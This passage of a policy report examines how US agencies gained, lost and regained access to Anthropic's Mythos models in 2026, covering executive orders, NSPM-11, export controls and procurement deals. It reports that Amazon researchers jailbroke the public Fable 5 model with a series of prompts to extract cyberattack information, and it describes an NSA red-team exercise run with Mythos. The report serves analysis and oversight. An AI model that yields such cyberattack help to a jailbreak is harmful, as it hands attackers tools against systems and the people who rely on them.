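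If a general prohibition existed, its legal position was odd. The March injunction barred seventeen agencies from rejecting Anthropic because of Trump's post, but it did not bind ONCD. ONCD could still have asked those agencies to hold off on other grounds, such as the danger of spreading a hacking tool too quickly. Only one of the five people is quoted describing the prohibition, and that person gave no reason for it. The word "arbitrarily" suggests the chief information officers had not heard one either.

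Anthropic briefed agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). The sessions varied but focused on defending systems against attacks that use models like Mythos Preview. It is awkward for a government to learn about a security threat mainly from the company selling the product, especially one it is fighting in court. A third source, who had talked to at least three chief information officers, said that several had decided they could not wait for access and were asking other companies for help. They were trying to patch known flaws faster, hear about new ones as early as possible, and automate more of the repairs.

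The fourth source was more sympathetic to ONCD. This person said that complaints varied by agency and that an office's eagerness for the model depended partly on how mature its security already was. Access was "not some magical silver bullet", because staff would still have to confirm each potential flaw the model found and decide what to do about it. The source also said ONCD had in some cases lobbied for wider access to advanced models, though its approach "may not be uniform".

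Good evidence supports the warning about silver bullets. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. By June the company was describing checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck in cybersecurity. An agency that already had a backlog of unpatched systems might have gained little from a longer list of flaws. Agencies also run a lot of software they did not write. When a vendor with access to Mythos Preview fixed a flaw, its government customers benefited by installing the update.

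That argument doesn't excuse the silence. Agencies have their own code that no vendor will scan for them, and a chief information officer who knew access was three months away could have hired and trained people in the meantime. ONCD did not respond to Nextgov/FCW's questions. In the preceding weeks, several of its senior officials, including the head of policy, had made plans to leave, which may partly explain why it was so hard to get an answer.

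### The quarrel over 70 more organizations

The White House was also trying to influence who outside government got the model. In late April, it objected to expanding Project Glasswing from roughly 50 to 120 members because of the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

A recent incident supported the worry about misuse. Lowenkron and Anderson reported that a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. If Anthropic had trouble controlling access with 50 partners, it would be unlikely to find it easier with 120.

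David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which drew on the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint and told Axios that it was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more organizations. Neither side published figures. The officials' concern was reasonable, since Claude had suffered outages and Anthropic was at times rationing its use at peak hours, as the *New York Times* reported in May. But Anthropic may also have been right, because a company short of computing power overall can still reserve enough for 120 important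 partners and let its ordinary customers wait.

No report mentions a formal order or a law that would have let the White House forbid the expansion. Anthropic still did not announce it until 2 June, after what its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) calls several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. The company had reason to avoid a second dispute with the administration while it was trying to resolve the first.

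The expansion that followed was about twice the size of the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic invited roughly 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. A spokesperson said in Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) that some were government organizations, but Anthropic did not name them. It is unclear whether the White House had changed its mind, or had won changes to the list or the safeguards.

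### Access by approval instead of by rule

The NSA got Mythos Preview before CISA, although the legal position alone would have suggested the opposite order. The NSA had a pressing need and, at some point, the backing of the White House chief of staff. It may also have been a more natural first partner for Anthropic, since the intelligence agencies already used Claude and the NSA has many skilled hackers. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but in none of them did the supply-chain risk designation determine who got the model.

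There was a decent case for approving agencies one at a time in April, since letting any agency sign up for such a dangerous tool would have been reckless. Individual approval also allowed terms suited to each agency, such as the NSA's limit on Americans' data.

But a careful approval process still needs criteria, and the chief information officers apparently had none. A Pentagon unit that wanted to keep an Anthropic product at least knew that Davies made the decision, what standard she applied and what plan to submit. A civilian agency that wanted Mythos Preview might have been waiting for Anthropic, OMB, ONCD or the president. In its email of 14 April, OMB had promised more information in the coming weeks, and the draft guidance could have supplied it. If the draft contained a procedure for requesting access, the people Nextgov/FCW spoke to had not received it by 10 June. Even an agency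 that got approval could be left without instructions, as CISA was.

Approvals of this kind can also become policy without anyone writing a rule. The officials who described the NSA's contract said the White House wanted it to serve as a model for other companies. This would be another example of what Tillipman calls regulating by contract, although this time the terms would be closer to Anthropic's. The NSA could agree not to use the model on Americans' data because it is supposed to focus on foreign intelligence. But Homeland Security and the Justice Department work with Americans' records every day, so that promise would be much harder for them to make.

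## What the president signed in June 2026

Trump had already signed two documents on the government's use of AI when chief information officers complained on 10 June that they had no guidance on Mythos Preview. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, concerns AI and cybersecurity. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, is a memorandum on AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Neither mentions Anthropic or the designation, and neither contains the workaround that Axios's sources described in April.

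### How the executive action stalled in May

In early May, officials disagreed on whether the government should review new AI models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process for future models "just like an FDA drug". Other officials, including Wiles and Sacks, quickly played this down. Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

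Economic and technology officials worried about slowing the release of new models, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack carried out with AI. They also disagreed about whether the Commerce Department or a national security agency should handle testing. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced new testing agreements with AI companies but had to take the web page down days later, and nobody told its staff why. Trump's trip to Beijing caused more delay, and one industry source expected no final decisions until the trip was over.

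AI companies were also hoping for rules on how they contract with the government. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), a reference site, Politico reported on a 16-page draft order that would forbid companies from "interfering" with the government's use of AI models and set tougher terms for ending contracts. The draft may have been a forerunner of NSPM-11, which has similar terms, but the link is unconfirmed.

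The cybersecurity order was ready first. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. It included Anthropic even though the Pentagon still formally considered the company a supply-chain risk. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

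Accounts of the reason differ. Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive term for people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could help China catch up, and that a voluntary process might later become mandatory. Semafor reported that the objections appealed to National Economic Council officials and Vance's staff.

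Some people said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order and thought it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, and Bessent was reportedly among those in the administration who wanted it signed. Former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory.

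Trump signed the order twelve days later. The main change was a shorter review period, which he cut from up to 90 days to up to 30, as SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. An industry source had complained to Axios about Treasury's leading role in finding software flaws, but Trump left that role in place. This suggests that the review's length was the objection that mattered most, or at least the easiest to satisfy.

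Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full draft, which has no passage about Anthropic or the designation. Anthropic therefore lost nothing because of the tech industry's late objections.

### Executive Order 14409

Here is how the features that Axios reported in April compare with what Trump signed:

| Reported in April | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
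|---|---|---|
| A way for agencies to get around the designation | None | None |
| Help for agencies taking on new models, including Mythos Preview | Homeland Security must ease access to the most capable models "where appropriate" | National security agencies must bring in advanced models quickly, from several vendors |
| Possible reversal of OMB's directive against using Anthropic | None | None |
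| A possible way to "dial down" the fight with Anthropic | None | A duty to end some contracts, with waivers of up to a year |

Section 2(c)(iii) of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the closest match to the reported draft. The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance through CISA. One purpose was to make it easier for federal agencies, states, localities and critical infrastructure operators, such as community banks and rural hospitals, to get cybersecurity tools. These could include "covered frontier models", but only "where appropriate".

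A covered frontier model is one with advanced hacking abilities, and Mythos Preview fits that description well. An agency waiting for the model could therefore cite the president's instruction that CISA help. But the words "where appropriate" let CISA refuse access it considered inappropriate. CISA also had to consult OMB and the national cyber director, whose offices had already kept agencies waiting since April. The clause is about cybersecurity, so it did not help an office that wanted Claude for summarizing documents.

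CISA's guidance on easing access to covered frontier models was due on 2 July, but the officials who had to set the threshold for those models had until 1 August. CISA might therefore have had to issue its guidance before the category was defined.

Section 3 contains the voluntary review. The director of the NSA uses a classified testing process to decide which models are covered. A developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

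Just Security, a legal website, points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, who may then have privileged access for an indefinite period. The text supports this reading, although Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) and many other news reports describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

The difference matters for a company like Anthropic, which had released Mythos Preview only to partners. If Anthropic had followed this process in April, the government could have received the model up to a month before Project Glasswing's members and had a say in choosing them. The White House objected that month to Anthropic's plan to add 70 organizations, but had no agreed procedure for raising the objection.

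Section 3 allows 30 days of early access for review, but it has no provision for an agency to buy the model or keep using it afterward.

Reactions to the order differed partly over how voluntary it was. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, welcomed the clause that rules out mandatory licensing. He also thought the shorter review gave companies more certainty but still saw "significant ambiguities", as quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. Christopher Koopman, the institute's chief executive, was more worried and warned that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all", according to Breaking Defense. Both have a point, since a developer can decline to submit a model but cannot stop the NSA from classifying it.

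The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the clause against licensing also does not address export controls, and a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. This omission became important to Anthropic within two weeks.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the May draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They feared that without it the government would keep getting access through back channels, on terms it settled case by case. The NSA got Mythos Preview in roughly this way, and the signed order did not clearly end the practice for agencies.

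Section 5 of the order preserves any authority that the law gives an agency head. Hegseth made the supply-chain risk designation under that kind of authority, so the order left it intact.

### What NSPM-11 requires of vendors

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to what it calls the national security enterprise, which includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that runs national security systems or has a national security role. It covers parts of the Energy Department and Homeland Security, but not most ordinary civilian work.

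Parts of the memorandum favor using Mythos models, and an NSA official who wanted to keep an Anthropic model could cite two sections. Section 2(a) calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Section 4(a) gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing procedures so they can quickly bring in such models from multiple vendors.

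Section 2(c) is stricter on vendors. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system their people depend on. The qualification "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" follows the last item, and it is unclear whether it also applies to the earlier ones.

On a strict reading, a vendor may make changes with permission but may never have the means to switch a system off. The White House's *Fact Sheet* is more lenient and requires a vendor to get prior approval to disable, degrade or modify a system. This reading seems more sensible, because agencies sometimes want a vendor to shut down a faulty model.

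Whether Anthropic broke this rule depends on what "prevent use" means. If it covers only technical control, Anthropic had a good defense, since the San Francisco court later found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its usage limits on the Pentagon. If it also covers contract terms, the two restrictions were a problem, because they were meant to prevent certain uses. The phrase "all lawful uses" does not appear in NSPM-11, and that demand still came from Hegseth's January memo.

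Under the penalty in section 3(b), agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The duty extends to subcontracts. An agency can end a contract for default, meaning the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault and usually means paying the company for work already done.

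Section 3(b) gave agencies little new power, because the government could already end contracts for convenience, but it required them to use the power they had. The threshold is vague because Trump did not say how many incidents make a pattern. Arguably, one long contract dispute is not a pattern that a company has "repeatedly" demonstrated. Trump also did not say what happens if agencies disagree, and the memorandum gives a company no right to respond before an agency decides.

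### An intelligence agency that wants to keep Mythos

The NSA was using Mythos Preview in the spring and was finalizing a classified contract with Anthropic. Suppose it wanted to keep the model for another year. Under section 3(b), the process would go roughly like this:

1. Someone decides whether Anthropic's conduct meets the threshold. If it does not, the NSA has no duty under the memorandum to end the contract and needs no waiver.
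2. If it does, the responsible official must set up a waiver process. The memorandum permits one but does not require it.
3. The NSA shows that the relationship is necessary to "responsibly steward" national security. Trump listed operational needs, testing and the sharing of threat intelligence among the possible grounds. The NSA could also point to its shortage of chips that can run rival models.
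4. The official grants an exception for a fixed period of no more than one year, with measures to reduce the risk and closer oversight.
5. Within 30 days, the agency head reports the exception in writing to the president's national security adviser and science and technology adviser. The agency head cannot delegate this report.

The memorandum gives Hegseth decisions about the Pentagon's computer systems and the director of national intelligence decisions about those of the intelligence agencies. The NSA is both part of the Pentagon and an intelligence agency, so either official could plausibly claim authority over its systems. Which of them decides could matter, because the director had no public quarrel with Anthropic.

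The two White House advisers would receive the report but would not have to approve the exception. Nobody would have to notify Congress of it, although Congress must be notified of waivers for Huawei equipment used in nuclear deterrence. The memorandum also does not cover renewals. A waiver granted on 1 July 2026 would expire by 1 July 2027, and the NSA could not be sure of getting another.

The waiver lifts only the duty to end contracts, which Trump created in the same memorandum. It does not affect the Section 4713 designation, which rests on a statute and could still block the next purchase from Anthropic, such as a contract for a newer Mythos model. Even with a waiver, the NSA would also need an exemption from Davies's order to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems.

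If Hegseth were granting the waiver, he could solve all of these problems by narrowing his finding and telling Davies to approve the exemption, but the director of national intelligence could do neither.

The CIA would have an easier time. It is not part of the Pentagon, so the designation does not bind it, and a waiver would remove the obstacle in the memorandum itself. Its lawyers might still worry about Trump's February post forbidding all use of Anthropic's technology. Trump did not rescind that post in NSPM-11, although section 3(f) expressly rescinded President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security.

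He arguably did so by implication, at least for national security agencies. It would be strange to create waivers for companies that resist the government's terms if agencies could never use the best-known one. The argument is reasonable, but a cautious lawyer would want the White House to confirm it.

NSPM-11 does not lift the designation. Like the executive order, the memorandum preserves the legal authority of agency heads, and the Pentagon acted as though nothing had changed. On 4 September, Alder (2026) reported in *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* that Michael still considered the company designated. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune".

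### How lawyers, supporters and critics read the memorandum

Few people doubted that the memorandum was about Anthropic. "There's no other interpretation," Shanahan, the retired general, told Breaking Defense. The outlet's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* also linked the waiver clause to the NSA's use of Mythos but did not report that anyone had granted a waiver.

Shanahan thought the memorandum came too late to affect the lawsuits, but might give the government a "do-over" if it lost in court, because it could cite the new policy and try again to cancel Anthropic's contracts. Tillipman, the procurement scholar, thought this was unlikely to work and said she had never read the memorandum as a hedge against losing.

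Tillipman seems right. Anthropic's main complaint was that the government had punished it for its public criticism, and a new policy would not fix that if the motive stayed the same. Section 3(b) requires terminations only to the extent the law permits. The government also did not need a new policy just to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had always accepted it could do.

Tillipman thought the administration was preparing for its next dispute, with whatever company. It wanted to depend less on single suppliers and to be able to remove contractors and subcontractors more easily. But the memorandum would achieve this only if officials wrote its provisions into individual contracts. "I'm waiting to see what that looks like in a clause," she said. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, agreed that the outcome would depend on the wording of each contract, and described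 the Anthropic dispute as "a contract issue that got out of hand".

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) similarly advised companies to expect contract requirements based on the memorandum's policies. But it went further than the text by describing section 3(b) as an order to end contracts with companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". Wishing for limits, or even negotiating for them, is not obviously a pattern of conduct against section 2. Contracting officers may still adopt the broader reading because it best fits the dispute behind the memorandum.

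The administration defends NSPM-11 by arguing that soldiers and intelligence officers must be able to rely on their tools when they need them most. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden. Nguyen's assessment is the more favorable and makes a fuller version of the administration's case. Nguyen argues that the government depends on AI that it did not build and cannot easily replace, so it has to use contracts to get some control. It can offer money and security partnerships, forbid "kill switches", and bring in several rival vendors so that no single one becomes a choke point.

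Even Nguyen thought the memorandum had settled only half of the dispute. It gave the government control over systems already in use, but left open who decides what the government may lawfully do with them. He wanted Congress to set the limits on domestic surveillance. That would have partly addressed Amodei's concern, because he objected to surveillance that is currently legal and the memorandum bans only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance.

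Horowitz saw more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admitted, and he approved of holding commanders responsible for how they use AI. But he asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. He also doubted that people would trust this administration to police itself.

Civil liberties groups were harsher. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Biden's version came with a framework that banned certain uses and required extra checks on risky ones, and Trump did not replace it with anything comparable. EPIC also objected to the memorandum's reference to the privacy of American "citizens", because the law also protects many noncitizens in the United States. The Next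 Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed.

### The follow-up documents

Much of what Trump signed was instructions to write other documents. Early in June, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was preparing a binding directive on cyber threats that involve AI. The executive order's framework for voluntary reviews was due on 1 August. On 3 August, a White House official said it had been ready on time. The official would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

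Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Axios reported in September that officials had presented it to companies in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies were essentially relying on memory.

People briefed on those meetings described some of the contents to Axios. The framework covers only closed models, which the public cannot download and run. During the review, the government would store a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and keep detailed logs of access. Companies would preferably submit models that were nearly ready for release. It was unclear who the trusted partners would be. None of the reported contents would help an agency that wanted to use Mythos after the review.

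NSPM-11 set most of its deadlines for 3 September and 3 October. By 3 September, Hegseth had to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. Shanahan thought modest changes were feasible but warned that a sweeping rewrite would be hard to do properly in three months. The update matters to the Anthropic dispute because one of the two restrictions concerns fully autonomous weapons, and stricter testing rules might have addressed some of Amodei's worries about reliability.

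There seems to be no public report that Hegseth issued the update. This is fairly weak evidence that he missed the deadline, because DefenseScoop (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the existing directive.

A general policy on AI in national security systems was due the same day, along with a classified annex. The review of purchasing procedures followed on 3 October. That review could have most helped an intelligence agency seeking an Anthropic model, because it was supposed to speed up the purchase of advanced models from several vendors. Trump did not require agencies to publish the policy or the review, so outsiders may never learn exactly what changed.

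### Whether the White House issued the draft guidance

OMB usually gives agencies formal instructions in numbered memoranda, and the White House publishes a list of them. In early July, the latest memorandum on the list was dated 24 June and covered encryption that can withstand quantum computers. No title on the list mentioned Anthropic or Mythos.

OMB sometimes uses these documents to tell agencies how to treat a particular company. In March 2025 it issued one memorandum about government contracts with the law firm Covington & Burling and another about the law firm Perkins Coie. It withdrew the Perkins Coie memorandum eleven days later.

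The list also has no memorandum from February or March 2026 telling agencies to drop Anthropic. If OMB did issue a directive against the company, as Axios's account of the table reads implied, it must have done so less formally, and it could have withdrawn the directive the same way.

The best evidence for the months after July is the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), updated on 14 October. It covers the bans, the designations, the lawsuits and Executive Order 14409, but includes no White House guidance on using Anthropic's models despite the designation.

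By the autumn, civilian agencies had less need of such guidance because they could buy Claude at a discount through GSA, the government's own purchasing office. On 27 October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to offer agencies 40% off Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

The White House most likely never issued the draft guidance. Such guidance has to reach the people who run agencies' computer systems, and the technology leaders in Nextgov/FCW's 10 June report were still waiting for it. The White House could have circulated a version privately, as it did with the review framework, and OMB's first message to agencies about Mythos Preview was an email that became public only through the press.

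## The June export controls and agency access afterwards

On 12 June, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer, so parts of the NSA lost access to a model that the rule did not forbid them to use.

Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 for the general public, with guardrails meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic had released it three days earlier, shortly after filing for an IPO.

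### A warning from Amazon

On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his company's researchers had got past the model's guardrails, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). They had used a series of prompts to extract information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. Security researchers call this a jailbreak. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests for that reason.

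Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed a report on the findings that Anthropic had shared. She told the Washington Examiner that the output could help someone find vulnerabilities and included test scripts that "could be turned into proof of concept code".

Wiles and Trump joined a series of White House meetings on the Friday, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). Officials also called Amodei several times. He argued that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the model's safeguards as a whole. Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision. That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department issued the restriction.

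Export controls mostly govern goods, software and technical data leaving the country, but they can also cover sharing technology with foreigners inside it. The June order did both, applying to everyone outside the United States and to foreign nationals within it, including some of Anthropic's own employees. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for all customers. The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

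### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Sacks gave the fullest official account in a post on X that Saturday. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly". He accused the company of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

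Semafor's unnamed sources gave a second reason, saying officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations, and that it does not allow its products to be used in China. The jailbreak is the better-supported reason. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and if officials had good evidence, it is odd that they did not use it while pressing Amodei to withdraw the model, although the evidence may have been classified.

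The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used the controls as a last resort. Both accounts could be true if the 90-minute deadline came after hours of calls.

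In its statement that Friday, Anthropic objected mainly to the standard. It disagreed that "a narrow potential jailbreak should be cause for recalling a commercial model" with hundreds of millions of users, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of advanced models.

This argument is good for ordinary models, since a determined tester can usually get around a model's safeguards, but it is weaker for Fable 5. Anthropic itself had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its hacking ability, so the case for releasing Fable 5 two months later depended heavily on the guardrails. An administration official made a similar distinction to Axios, saying that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos.

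The official also said that any future model crossing that threshold would have to go through the government before release. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which made such reviews voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. But a company that expects an export ban if it skips the review has little choice. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, worried that the episode could make AI companies less open with the government about their models.

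### How an export rule cut off the NSA

Some NSA analysts learned on a Friday in June that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The immediate cause was Anthropic's decision to shut the model off for everyone. The June rule restricted foreign nationals, so it does not by itself explain why an American agency lost access.

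A U.S. official partly explained why Anthropic and the government did not quickly make an exception for the NSA, one of the country's main cyber agencies, in comments that the defense editor of *The Economist* posted on X. The official said that the NSA's red teams, which are authorized to attack the agency's own side to find weaknesses, had been using Mythos under Project Glasswing. They apparently had no separate agreement that gave them access when Anthropic withdrew the model. The classified contract that the NSA was finalizing in May might have done so if it had been in force and had covered Mythos 5.

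The official's explanation is incomplete, because Project Glasswing began with Mythos Preview, which was not one of the two restricted models. Nextgov/FCW reported that CISA had full access to Mythos Preview on 17 June, five days after the shutdown. One of Defense One's two sources said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. Some NSA offices most likely lost the newest model and kept an older one. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking, so those offices probably lost little capability.

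The official's account could mean that the red teams lost every version, which would have left them worse off. The timing was also poor. That month, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that advanced AI could sharply change cyber threats within months.

In NSPM-11, Trump had just told national security agencies to make sure that no vendor could disable a model their people depended on. Anthropic then disabled such a model because of an order from another part of the government. A contract clause could have helped only if it required Anthropic to keep a separate service running for American agencies, which the export rule did not forbid.

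### The claim that Mythos "broke into" classified systems

The loss of access drew attention partly because of a remark in June by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He quoted the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and did it "in hours". *The Economist* cited the remark, and many people online took it to mean that AI had become far more dangerous than they had thought.

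The same U.S. official told the magazine's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to the official, NSA staff were using the model in an authorized red-team exercise on internal networks so that they could fix any security weaknesses it found.

The correction comes from one unnamed official, via a social media post, so it is not especially strong evidence either. But it fits what the NSA was known to be doing with the model, and no one has reported a real intrusion. Mythos may still have performed very well. A red team that gets into a system has in a sense broken into it, and the official did not say how many systems the exercise covered or how often the model succeeded. The phrases "almost all" and "in hours" come from Warner's account of a private conversation and are a poor basis for judging what the model can do.

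### The return of the two models

Senior Anthropic technical staff went to Washington the weekend after the order to meet White House officials. The first result came on 26 June, when the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to selected organizations, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The permission covered more than 100 "trusted" American organizations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

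Park (2026), in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs*, adds that the group included government agencies and that their non-American employees could use the model too. Park relied on other outlets' reports, so this evidence is weak. If it is right, the government had dropped the nationality test for organizations it trusted, and some agencies could regain access to Mythos 5 after two weeks.

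Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 1 July in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that Commerce had allowed both models to return to their respective users. The shutdown had lasted less than three weeks. Lifting the controls removed the cause of the NSA's loss of access, but the agency, as part of the Pentagon, still needed some form of permission to use a designated company's product.

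### What replaced the $1 deal

Outside the Pentagon, Anthropic's business with the government recovered quickly. GSA had canceled its $1 offer for Claude in February but reversed the cancellation in April because of the injunction. By August, millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under such promotional deals, according to FedScoop.

The Claude offer, by then priced at $1 per user, was due to end on 30 September. Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that GSA's website showed a one-month extension. The replacement, announced on 27 October, gives agencies 40% off and charges them by usage. GSA was treating Anthropic much like its competitors. OpenAI had made the same change in September, with discounted usage-based prices until the end of 2028, while Google was still offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency until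 15 November.

For agencies, the new terms are a large price increase presented as a discount, and they are also harder to budget for. Wilkinson quotes Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who warned that "a small group of power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. An office that uses a model to read millions of lines of code would be such a user.

The discount covers purchases made directly from Anthropic and will extend to those made through cloud providers in the coming months. State, local and tribal governments can also use it. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) that the agreement will save the government $1 billion, which presumably depends on agencies buying large amounts of Claude.

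### Which civilian agencies use Claude again

Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local government organizations now use Claude, but does not say how many are federal. Weekly users of Claude for Government, the version built to federal security standards, have increased about eightfold since February, and use across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year.

These are the company's own figures. The 20-fold growth starts from a low base because the first GSA deal was only about two months old in October 2025. The eightfold figure is more informative. If the February count predates Trump's order at the end of that month, agency use rose above its level before the order.

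The Department of Health and Human Services is the clearest case of a named department returning to Anthropic. It disabled its department-wide Claude service in March. By late October it had given Anthropic a sole-source award (a contract without competing bids), which FedScoop reported was still raising questions. Wilkinson cited the award as a sign that Anthropic's relations outside the Pentagon were solid.

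CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, was using a Mythos model to scan government code by early July. Anthropic also says a security team at an unnamed federal agency used Mythos to find and patch a flaw in about two days. The flaw would have let an attacker take over a critical production system, and human testers had missed it a month earlier. In another of Anthropic's accounts, a cybersecurity professional at a different unnamed "major agency" found and fixed bugs in critical financial systems. Vendors pick their best examples for such announcements, so these accounts show that agencies were using the models but not how often the models succeed.

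Claude for Government also became generally available on 30 September, with approval at FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the government's security program for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An agency that wanted Claude for office work or programming in the autumn therefore had a contract, a price and an approved service, whereas in April it had at most a court order.

### The Pentagon after the six months

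The Pentagon was still using Claude when Trump's six-month phase-out ended on 27 August. On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier.

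The Pentagon had planned for the short overrun, since in April Davies had moved the removal deadline to 29 September. Some parts of the military still worked to the earlier date. The Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on a memo obtained by Breaking Defense.

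Under Michael's schedule, classified use would end around 30 September. It is unclear whether his 90% figure included the NSA, which had White House approval to keep using an Anthropic model. Davies could also exempt a mission-critical use from the deadline.

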